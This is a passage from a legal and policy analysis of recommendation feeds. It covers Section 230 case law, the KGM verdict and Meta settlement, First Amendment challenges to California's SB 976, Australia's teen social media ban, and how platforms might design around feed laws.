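Neither approach has been quick. New York passed its law in June 2024 and will start enforcing it in January 2027, 31 months later. The Commission issued its rabbit-hole findings, which are still preliminary, 33 months after opening the TikTok investigation. From January 2027, New York's rule will bind every covered platform at once, while a decision against TikTok would not directly require Instagram to change anything. The TikTok Lite case went much faster, probably because the rewards were new and easy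 to withdraw, whereas TikTok's main feed is the core of its business.

Political pressure is a greater problem for risk duties because officials have more to decide. The Commission chooses which platforms to investigate and what counts as enough mitigation, and it also negotiates trade deals. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. EU lawmakers and consumer advocates, by contrast, have accused the Commission of failing to enforce its existing rules (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). When a case stalls, an outsider can't easily tell whether the cause is weak evidence or political pressure.

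Officials can also misuse a broad idea of harm. To limit a run of videos about sadness, a platform has to identify which videos are about sadness, and a government could press it to do the same with protest or religion. The requirement to consider free expression when choosing mitigation measures is a safeguard, but a company facing a large fine may still recommend less of any subject the regulator mentions. New York's content-neutral definition gives officials less opportunity to press platforms about particular subjects.

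## Whether recommending content should cost a platform its immunity

Under the EU's risk duties, regulators decide which platforms to investigate. Some American lawmakers would rather remove a platform's immunity for posts it recommends and leave enforcement to lawsuits by the people it has harmed. American courts disagree about whether Section 230 already allows such lawsuits.

### What Section 230 protects

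*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Holmes explains that courts have applied the protection to decisions both to carry posts and to remove them. A platform remains responsible for material it develops itself.

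Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two cases from the early internet. CompuServe escaped liability for defamation in 1991 because it exercised little control over what it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Companies therefore had a legal reason not to moderate, a problem that lawyers call the moderator's dilemma. Section 230 removed this problem by protecting services whether or not they moderated.

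### Publishing or the platform's own speech

Publishers have always chosen what to print and where to put it. In Force v. Facebook (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas material to people likely to support the group. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 230 barred the claims because arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of publishing, even when software does it. The statute supports this reading, since its definitions include software that picks, chooses and organises content.

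The Fourth Circuit agreed in M.P. v. Meta (2025). Dylann Roof murdered M.P.'s father and eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015, and the lawsuit blamed Facebook for radicalising Roof. The opinion said the claims failed because they attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child*, 2025).

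Both cases produced partial dissents that distinguished users' posts from Facebook's own suggestions. In Force, Chief Judge Robert Katzmann argued that when Facebook proposes a friend or group, it sends its own message. Judge Allison Rushing wrote in M.P. that recommending a group "is Facebook's own speech, for which it can be held liable" (quoted in MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*). The M.P. majority replied that the complaint did not allege that Facebook had recommended a specific hate group to Roof.

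The dissenters' argument is strongest for suggestions like "you may want to join this group", which no user wrote. It is weaker for a recommended video, because although the platform implies that the viewer will like the video, any injury comes from the video's content, which a user provided.

In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a video. Nylah Anderson, who was 10, died after TikTok's For You page showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court reasoned that Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. The Supreme Court had said about eight weeks earlier that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed, so the court concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's "own first-party speech", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s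 Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

The last step does not follow from the first two. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the readers still wrote the letters. If choosing a post turned it into the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect hardly any publishing, because publishers always choose. That reading would also make the statute's protection of users hard to explain. Resharing a post endorses it more clearly than ranking it by formula does, so users who reshare posts might also lose protection under the Third Circuit's reasoning.

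### What the top courts have left undecided

The Supreme Court had a chance to settle this question in 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American killed by Islamic State (ISIS) attackers in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group recruit by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that Section 230 protected those recommendations, at least if the algorithm treated ISIS videos like any others, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court agrees to hear nine new cases*.

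The justices decided a companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, on different grounds, holding unanimously that the platforms had not knowingly given substantial help to an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies had built systems that matched all kinds of content with interested users, and had done nothing special for ISIS. The court then found that the Gonzalez complaint would probably fail under the same standard, so it did not rule on Section 230.

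The Supreme Court has not returned to the question. TikTok dropped its appeal in Anderson, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, and in October 2025 the justices refused to hear M.P.'s appeal (Insurance Journal, 2025). A family can therefore sue TikTok in federal court in Philadelphia, but probably not in Baltimore, over a recommended video.

New York's highest court also avoided the question, on 23 November 2026. Survivors of a 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket and relatives of the victims had sued several platforms for addicting and radicalising the gunman, Payton Gendron. A lower appeals court dismissed the cases in 2025, holding that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the recommendations (Cahill, *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social*, 2025). The top court upheld the dismissal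 four to three, but for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit it gave a different reason, holding that Gendron's decision to commit murder was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation. The three dissenters would have let those claims proceed, and pointed out that Gendron's diary described an online "addict" (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026).

The ruling leaves other lawsuits open. Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority limited the ruling to cases where addictive features harmed someone other than the plaintiff. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could link a platform's design to young users' mental health.

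These cases suggest that immunity is often not the only obstacle. The Fourth Circuit also found that M.P.'s claims failed under South Carolina law regardless of immunity, as Meta (2025) reminded the Supreme Court. Even without Section 230, someone who blames a recommendation for another person's violence would usually struggle to prove causation.

### Suing over the design

Many plaintiffs now avoid the question by suing over a product's design instead of the posts. They build on Lemmon v. Snap, a 2021 case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died in a car crash after one of them used the filter at very high speed. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing anyone's posts.

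The addiction lawsuits apply this reasoning to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In the Buffalo case, the plaintiffs argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of what content they showed (Everytown Law, *Brief for Plaintiffs Appellants*, 2026). TechFreedom, a think tank that supported the companies, replied that these features are "editorial decisions" about how to display users' material (TechFreedom, *Section 230 protects platforms from liability for recommendation algorithms*).

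Neither side can completely separate the feed from its contents, because the posts are always part of what keeps people scrolling. But a plaintiff who lost sleep to an endless feed does not need to show that any particular post was harmful, and the company could fix the problem without removing any posts. The design argument therefore suits claims about compulsive use much better than claims about radicalisation. In the Buffalo case, as Halligan noted, the plaintiffs accepted that racist content was a necessary link between the platforms and the shooting.

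A personalised ranking system is harder to classify than infinite scroll because it holds a user's attention by choosing posts, an activity the Second and Fourth Circuits call publishing.

### The KGM verdict

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It was the first jury to consider the addiction theory against the two companies, and it awarded her $6 million.

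Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that KGM was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July (Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)), so a California appeals court can now decide whether the design argument avoids the immunity.

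A separate group of about 2,400 lawsuits is in federal court in California. Meta appealed after the district court refused to dismiss claims there, but on 10 August the Ninth Circuit said it had no power to hear the appeal yet. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, points out that the judges did not rule on what Section 230 covers.

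A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case early, but if the judge refuses, the company may have to go through a full trial before it can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this will burden small services as well as large ones. Unlike Meta, a hobby forum might be unable to afford a trial and have to settle a case it would have won.

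### The Meta settlement

A federal trial of claims by four states began in Oakland on 18 August and ended the following week in a settlement. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put the amount at $17 billion, which is the maximum. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the court papers and found that Meta guaranteed about $12.2 billion over ten years. The rest depends mainly on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to similar limits on teenagers' use, and on whether the most profitable of them also face payments to the states.

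The agreement, which the judge approved on 26 August, covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The guaranteed yearly instalments come to about $1.17 billion, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the new limits on teenagers' use may matter more to the company than the payments.

Meta has four months to introduce the chronological option for teenagers. It can still moderate that feed for security, platform integrity or legal reasons, and under the agreement such moderation does not count as personalisation. Meta can't preselect either feed when it asks teenagers to choose, and must repeat the offer every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. A parent using the supervision tools can impose the chronological feed.

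The settlement does not resolve the Section 230 question, because Meta denied liability and the states' claims concerned deceptive practices and children's data. It also does not end private lawsuits, and thousands of claims by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion in a related case.

### The EU's test of knowledge

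European law protects a hosting service until it knows about illegal material, and then requires it to act quickly. A service can also lose protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the material. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay could lose its protection if it helped sellers promote particular offers.

The court applied the test to recommendations in YouTube and Cyando (2021), two copyright cases. It held that YouTube did not have specific knowledge of illegal videos merely because it automatically indexed uploads, offered a search function and recommended videos based on users' profiles. The Digital Services Act repeats this rule in its preamble. Automated recommendation alone therefore does not remove a platform's protection, although the largest platforms must assess the risks their recommendations create.

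In December 2025 the court limited hosting protection in a different way. In Russmedia, an anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use hosting protection to avoid its duties under data protection law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check who was placing them. These duties did not depend on whether the marketplace recommended the advertisement, so a site that listed everything by date could face them too.

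### Paid promotion and bots in Brazil

Until 2025, platforms in Brazil were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that this rule gave people too little protection. Platforms can now be liable for most illegal posts if they fail to act after a complaint. For claims about damage to someone's reputation, they are still liable only if they disobey a court order. They also have a broader duty to prevent the mass spread of certain very serious material, such as child abuse images and incitement to terrorism.

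The court created a stricter rule for paid advertisements, paid boosts and artificial distribution networks, which use bots to spread posts. In those cases it presumes the platform is liable, even if nobody has complained. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the material down.

Ordinary recommendation does not trigger the presumption. Treating advertising differently makes practical sense, because a platform takes money for each promotion and can review it before it runs. It is harder to justify applying the presumption to bots on those grounds, since their operators try to hide them. The defence of diligence partly addresses this problem.

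The table compares how these rules would treat the same illegal post. It leaves aside design claims and special duties for grave material.

| How the post reached the user | Fourth Circuit | Third Circuit | EU | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Immune | Probably immune | Immune until the platform knows | Usually immune until someone complains |
| Chronological feed | Immune | Not decided | Immune until the platform knows | Usually immune until someone complains |
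| Personalised feed | Immune | Not immune | Immune until the platform knows | Usually immune until someone complains |
| Paid promotion | Probably immune | Probably not immune | Same, unless the platform played an active role | Presumed liable |

Only the Third Circuit treats a personalised feed as enough in itself to remove a platform's immunity. A rule based on complaints has its own drawback, because a platform can avoid legal risk by removing whatever anyone complains about.

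### What a cautious platform would stop recommending

Suppose Congress removed immunity for every recommended post. On the example platform described earlier, the classifier missed 50,000 of the million violating posts each day and passed 98 million permitted ones. For simplicity, assume that the violating posts are the ones that could support a lawsuit. Suppose also that the company earns $1 in advertising from each post it recommends and pays an average of $500 in legal expenses for each violating post it recommends.

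The company then loses money on any post with more than a 0.2% chance of being a violation. A post with a 1% chance would cost $5 on average and earn $1, so the company would stop recommending it, even though 99 out of 100 such posts are harmless. The average post that passed the classifier has a 0.05% chance of being a violation, so it would cost about 25 cents and still be profitable. If the legal cost rose above $2,000, even that post would lose money, and the company would have a reason to stop recommending posts altogether.

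Posts that resemble harmful ones, such as advice on recovering from an eating disorder or footage of a war, would be most at risk. EFF (2023) predicted that if platforms lost Section 230 immunity completely, many would "intensively filter and censor user speech". If only recommendations lost immunity, a company could leave a doubtful post up and stop promoting it. Followers could still find the post, but few others would on an app where most people watch strangers' videos.

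Craigslist provides some evidence of how companies respond to legal risk. In 2018, Congress voted to remove immunity for certain claims involving sex trafficking and prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including the parts people used for ordinary dating.

The effect would also depend on the type of claim. Victims of violence would often fail on causation, as the Buffalo plaintiffs did. Defamation is easier to connect to a recommendation because the false statement itself does the damage, which grows as more people see it. A company can't easily check whether a woman who accuses her former employer of assault is telling the truth, so it might stop recommending such accusations. A broad repeal could therefore do more to suppress accusations against powerful people than to compensate victims of extremism. The early House bills reduced this danger by covering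 only certain claims or injuries.

### Whether a chronological service would moderate less

A chronological service would keep its immunity under this proposal, however bad its posts were and even if it knew about them. It might still moderate as much as it does now. Platforms already have immunity in most of the United States, yet they remove enormous numbers of posts because advertisers and users dislike them and because other countries' laws require it. But a chronological service would have less legal reason to moderate than a competitor with a personalised feed, and it could not demote doubtful posts.

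The proposal could also revive the moderator's dilemma. The court in *Anderson* treated a feed as the platform's own speech because the company chooses what to promote, and *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns that this reasoning could expose a platform to lawsuits for demoting posts as well as promoting them. A company that ranked hateful videos lower might then have less protection than one that showed them in the order they were posted. Congress could prevent this by stating that demoting a post for safety reasons does not forfeit immunity, but courts would have to decide which demotions qualified.

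In the Buffalo case, New York's attorney general concluded in 2022 that Gendron had become radicalised on 4chan, an anonymous message board with little moderation. 4chan sorts discussions largely by their latest reply and does not personalise them, so it would have kept its immunity under a rule that removed immunity for recommending content. The more heavily moderated platforms with personalised feeds would have lost theirs.

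## Whether ranking is protected speech

If a feed is the platform's own speech, as the Third Circuit held in the blackout-challenge case, the platform may lose its immunity but gain a defence under the First Amendment. States would then have to justify laws like California's and New York's under demanding constitutional tests. If ranking is not speech, states can regulate it almost as freely as they regulate car design.

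### Newspapers, parades and feeds

The argument for protection starts with court cases about older media. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. It later held that California couldn't make a utility company put another group's material in its billing envelopes, and that Massachusetts couldn't make parade organisers include a group whose message they rejected. In each case, carrying the unwanted message would have changed what the newspaper, company or organiser was saying.

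Platforms apply these cases to feeds in four steps:

1. Choosing and arranging other people's words can itself be expression.
2. A platform does this when it removes, labels, demotes or promotes posts according to its own standards.
3. The choices are still the company's when software carries them out.
4. A law that changes which posts appear, or their order, therefore changes what the company is expressing, so the state has to justify it.

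Hosting other people's speech is not always a form of expression. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre's owner to admit students handing out pamphlets and collecting signatures. Shoppers were unlikely to take the pamphlets for the owner's opinions.

### What *Moody* decided and left open

The leading case on feeds is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned 2021 Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not analysed the challenges properly, and sent the cases back. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds. That explanation had a majority because four other justices joined her entire opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*.

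The majority accepted the platforms' argument as it applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, at least where the companies were applying their own content standards. Texas's law would have made them show and promote posts they objected to, much as a Florida law had once made newspapers print replies. EFF reads the ruling as protecting customised feeds too, provided the company selects posts according to its own rules.

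The majority did not decide what happens when a company applies no such rules. In a footnote, it set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, wrote separately that she was concerned software can weaken the connection between a human decision and what the platform does. In her view, an algorithm that simply shows people "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like" may not be carrying out anyone's editorial judgment.

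Few large feeds fit the footnote's description exactly. X's formula adds up predictions about the viewer, but X says it also ranks posts lower if they solicit replies, which is a policy about content. Much of the later litigation is about whether courts should judge such a feed as a whole or separate the predictions from the policies.

### NetChoice's first case against SB 976

That litigation has centred on SB 976, the California law that requires a parent's consent before a minor gets a personalised feed. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to stop it. At the end of 2024 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, blocked two other parts of the law but not the feed rule. The Ninth Circuit put the whole law on hold during the appeal, then mostly agreed with Davila in September 2025. Its opinion, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), rested largely on questions of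 proof and did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech.

NetChoice argued that the feed rule was invalid for everyone. To win that argument, it had to show that the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, across every site the law might cover. Nelson mentioned ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb as sites that might be covered, but NetChoice had explained in detail only how YouTube, Facebook and Instagram work. Nelson conceded that current doctrine might make such proof "unrealistic".

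NetChoice also argued that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to its own members. The court said this depends on how each company's algorithm works. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". The court needed evidence from each company to decide where its feed fell between those extremes, so the companies would have to sue for themselves.

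### How the level of scrutiny decides a case

Even if ranking is speech, a state can sometimes restrict it. A content-based rule, which restricts speech because of its subject or message, must pass strict scrutiny, and few laws do. The state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way of serving it. A content-neutral rule applies whatever people are saying and faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

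The Ninth Circuit applied both tests to SB 976, which also requires platforms to hide like counts from minors and keep their accounts private unless a parent agrees otherwise. The court held that the like-count rule was content-based, because a platform could show a minor a post but not say how many people had liked it. The rule failed because California could have encouraged sites to offer voluntary filters instead. The private-account rule limits who can see a minor's posts, whatever the posts say, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and left it in place, though it admitted the rule was not "perfectly tailored". The classification decided the outcome for each rule, since California defended both as protecting children's mental health and the court discussed no research on either.

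A court's view of the feed rule would probably matter just as much.

| How a court classifies the feed rule | What the state must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Not a limit on speech | A rational reason for the rule | The rule survives |
| A content-neutral limit on speech | An important interest, and a rule not much broader than necessary | Uncertain, and dependent on evidence |
| A content-based limit on speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive alternative | The rule probably fails, because the state could promote voluntary controls |

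The Ninth Circuit held that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral, although it found the exemption for shopping and review sites a close question. Courts would therefore most likely apply intermediate scrutiny if the feed rule restricts speech at all. Under that test, the experiments on ranked feeds would support California's case more strongly on time spent than on teenagers' mental health.

The state's choice of examples matters too. At a hearing in June 2026, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a blackout-challenge video reached her feed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. That injury came from what the video showed. If a state relies mainly on such cases, rather than on teenagers who can't stop scrolling, a court could conclude that its feed rule is a proxy for restricting dangerous subjects, as the New York Civil Liberties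 Union said of New York's bill, and treat the rule as content-based.

### The August 2026 ruling

Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately later in 2025 and described their recommender systems in detail. On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rule, concluding that the companies were unlikely to show that their personalised feeds were speech (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Davila therefore did not have to choose a level of scrutiny.

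Each company had claimed that its feed conveys a message. YouTube's was that the user will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Davila thought these messages all amounted to "we think you will find this content interesting", with the user's own data determining the content, so the feed was "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform can show someone cat videos because that person has watched similar ones to the end, even if its directors have no opinion on the subject.

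Davila distinguished moderation from personalisation because people at the company decide what to exclude. A rule against hate speech expresses the judgment that hate speech is bad. The companies argued that moderation and personalisation were too intertwined to separate, but Davila found that each system first filters posts under the company's standards and then ranks the rest using predictions about the user. SB 976 restricts only the personalisation. Davila added that these systems may promote material that the companies' standards condemn, such as encouragement of self-harm, which makes it harder to see the feed as a statement of the company's values.

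The companies also relied on a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing data to market drugs to them. They argued that if a drug company can use data to tailor its sales pitch, a platform should be able to use data to tailor a feed. Davila accepted that data can make a message more persuasive, but held that there must be a message. A personalised feed could contain anything, so it doesn't necessarily have a message as a sales pitch does.

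### How well the mirror comparison holds up

Davila's order separates moderation from ranking more neatly than the software does, since companies such as X also demote posts while ranking them. But California's law restricts only the use of information about the user, so a company keeps most of its power to apply its own standards. This supports Davila's result better than the idea that moderation and ranking happen at separate stages.

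The companies have a stronger argument about the weights. When X quadrupled the value of replies between people who follow each other, someone there apparently decided that those conversations deserved more space. The First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's similar decision to give local news more room. Davila held that choosing an objective such as engagement is not expressive by itself, and would presumably say the same of a weight that ignores what posts contain.

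Personal recommendations are also normally speech, even when they depend on the listener. A librarian who suggests a novel because a reader enjoyed the author's last one is expressing an opinion. EPIC argued, in a brief quoted by Davila, that ranking systems evaluate users and are "blind to the meaning" of what they select. The librarian understands the novel's meaning, but this difference may shrink as companies use language models to analyse posts before ranking them.

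The companies can also argue from precedent. The footnote in *Moody* concerns feeds that respond solely to behaviour, and Meta argued that Facebook's does not, because content standards also shape it. Davila answered that some moderation does not make an entire feed expressive. But his comparison of feeds to "dumb pipes" comes from a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, which the majority did not adopt. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, described the ruling as a blow to both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

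Davila's reasoning could also leave platforms worse off in injury lawsuits. A platform that loses Section 230 protection because a recommendation is its own speech might expect First Amendment protection instead. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes that the order calls this expectation into question, so a platform could end up with neither protection.

### Teenagers' right to receive posts

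The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation made this argument to the Ninth Circuit in September 2026. Mackey (2026) wrote in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the law "frustrates young people's ability to use the internet to its full potential". The argument applies even if a ranking system expresses nothing, because the posts it delivers are other users' speech and teenagers have an interest in seeing them.

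Davila rejected the companies' version of this argument because SB 976 removes no posts and minors can still search for any of them. The companies replied that their platforms hold too much material for search to be enough. Search alone is limited, since a teenager can't search for a subject they have never heard of, but minors can also find posts through followed accounts and lists of popular posts, and a parent can restore the personalised feed.

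Allowing parental consent may not be enough to save SB 976. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred shops from selling violent video games to minors, even though parents could still buy the games for them. That law faced strict scrutiny because it singled out violent content, so the comparison helps EFF much less if SB 976 is content-neutral.

### The appeal and other state laws

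The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed rule in the meantime. Meta said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). Davila refused on 21 August, finding that the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

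On 10 September the platforms asked the Ninth Circuit to block the restrictions, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported. California responded in a 6 October brief, quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled or suspended the law by early December, so California can enforce the feed rule for users the platforms know are minors.

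More litigation is likely whatever the Ninth Circuit decides. Judge Davila's ruling was preliminary, and he acknowledged that further evidence could show that the rule is unconstitutional. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to consider SB 976's age checks, partly because they were not due to start until 2027. That reason no longer applies from 1 January 2027, and adults who object to proving their age could bring their own challenge.

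On 4 November the three companies also sued over AB 1709, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. AB 1709 is apparently the ban on personalised feeds for under-16s that California's governor signed in September. If the ban has no exception for parental consent, California will find it harder to argue that the law leaves the decision to families.

NetChoice already calls New York's rules unconstitutional. Davila's reasoning would help the state defend them, because New York and California define an addictive feed in almost the same way, but federal courts in New York don't have to follow rulings from California. New York led 23 other states, including Texas, in supporting California at the Ninth Circuit in 2025.

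The same reasoning would give much less support to Virginia's one-hour limit. Virginia limits time spent reading and posting as well as time on a ranked feed, so it could not plausibly claim that its law does not restrict speech. California's one-hour default, which Davila allowed, covers only personalised feeds.

### Australia's implied freedom

Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech. The High Court has held that it implies a freedom of political communication, because voters can't choose a government properly without discussing politics. Judges ask whether a law burdens that communication and, if so, whether it pursues a legitimate purpose by proportionate means. Unlike American judges, they don't sort laws into fixed levels of scrutiny. They also don't need to decide whether a feed is a platform's speech, because the freedom protects public debate rather than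 a particular speaker.

The Australian cases concern the minimum-age law for social media accounts. The government accepted in court documents that the law limits how young people discuss politics online, but argued that protecting them justifies the limit (Sinha, 2026, *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*). The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the limit is proportionate to that aim.

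Seven judges of Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's social media ban for children on 3 and 4 November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney-based rights group, claims that the ban improperly takes the implied freedom of political communication from millions of young Australians, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Two 15-year-olds were also plaintiffs but left the case over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if it failed.

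Reddit also claims that the law is invalid. According to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026), Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, called the ban a "very profound restriction on political debate" because under-16s can't post or reply. He argued that the law also fails to protect children, who can still see vast amounts of material without an account and face bullying on gaming sites. If particular features worried the government, he said, "it should regulate the features, which it has not done".

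That criticism has some merit. A 15-year-old without an account can still watch recommended videos on a site that shows them to logged-out visitors, but can't join an argument there about school funding. A rule that changed the feed and left accounts alone would burden political debate much less. Joanna Davidson, for the government, told the court that children are more vulnerable to addictive features because their brains are still developing. This explains why children need more protection than adults, but not why they have to lose their accounts.

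Weak compliance could also affect the judges' view. Government research published in March found that seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Reddit can argue that a ban so many children evade does little to protect them. The figure also suggests that the ban has restricted debate less than Reddit claims, but the government would struggle to defend a law on the grounds that people break it.

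Reddit's fallback argument is that the law does not cover it, because it does not rely on networks of friends as other social media do. If the court accepted only that argument, the ban would still apply to the other nine platforms. The argument looks difficult to win, since the legal test is whether social interaction between users is a significant purpose of the service, and strangers arguing in a comment thread are interacting. The High Court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and neither side will be able to appeal its ruling.

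## How services can avoid the definitions

A law that courts uphold may still change little if companies redesign their products to fall outside it. New York's restrictions don't start until 25 January 2027, so most ways around them are still hypothetical. Australia's feature test has applied since March 2026, and its wording already closes some loopholes.

### Ranking without a stored profile

In New York and California, a platform can avoid the definition of an addictive feed by ranking posts by overall popularity. TikTok already offers Europeans a feed of popular local and global videos, which it built to comply with EU law. Both states chose to allow a single list for everyone, so a platform that uses one is hardly evading the law.

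A popularity list starts to resemble a personalized feed if the company makes it very narrow. New York exempts technical information about the device, which arguably includes its language setting, and location data that the platform doesn't keep. The text published by Counsel Stack lets a platform combine these exceptions. A company could therefore show a teenager whatever is popular this evening among people nearby whose phones are set to Spanish. With 500 districts, 10 languages and 4 parts of the day, it would have 20,000 different lists. Deleting the location makes little difference, because the app can get the same location again every night if the phone is kept in the same bedroom.

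No company appears to have tried this, and such lists would be much cruder than predictions from a child's viewing history. Australia's wording would prevent it anyway. The eSafety Commissioner's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform* treats location, age and contact lists as account information, so using any of them to select posts can count as a recommender feature. The drawback is that a feed of local news counts too. New York could instead require each list to serve a minimum number of people.

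A company could also adjust the feed based on what someone does during one visit, then delete the data. This doesn't avoid the definitions in New York and California if the data concern earlier interactions with other users' posts, but it might work if they concern only interactions with the company's own material. For example, an app could open with six short clips made by the company, on subjects from football to make-up, and measure how long a child watches each one. Because the child has interacted only with the company's media, the app could apparently use the results to rank other users' videos until the visit ends.

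This too is only a possibility, and Kentucky's bill would probably prevent it, because a child who watches a clip has not expressly submitted any information. An app could still ask children what they want to watch today and use their answers.

### Follows, searches and notifications

New York exempts posts from accounts, pages and groups that a user has subscribed to, which gives platforms a reason to encourage children to subscribe to as many as possible. A platform might show new users a "Dance" page containing thousands of strangers' videos, and a child who subscribed to ten such pages would have a feed that almost never ran out.

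The statute limits this tactic. The child must request the material "expressly and unambiguously", which should rule out pre-ticked boxes. Users must also have shared the videos to the page. If software sorts videos into the Dance page, the exception probably doesn't apply, but a page built from a hashtag that users add is harder to classify. The platform still couldn't order the page by the child's viewing history, although Kentucky's looser exception might allow that.

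A service could also avoid the definitions by using personalised suggestions of accounts to shape a chronological feed. In the X experiment, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, so a few weeks of suggestions could affect what they see for much longer. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that a personalised suggestion of an account counts as a recommendation.

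The search exception covers posts that respond only to a specific search, but a platform could personalise the query instead of the results. It might show a child who lingers on dieting videos a button labelled "what I eat in a day". Everyone who taps the button gets the same results, but the platform used profiling to decide who would see the button. The label isn't user media because the company wrote it. A court would have to decide whether tapping it is a search by the user. Limiting the exception to words the user typed or spoke would settle that question.

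Moving recommendations into private messages looks less promising. New York exempts direct and private communications, but a public video doesn't obviously become one when the platform's bot forwards it to a child. An addictive feed must contain multiple pieces of media, shown together or one after another, so a single notification about one video would probably fall outside the definition, while a daily series of notifications would probably fall within it.

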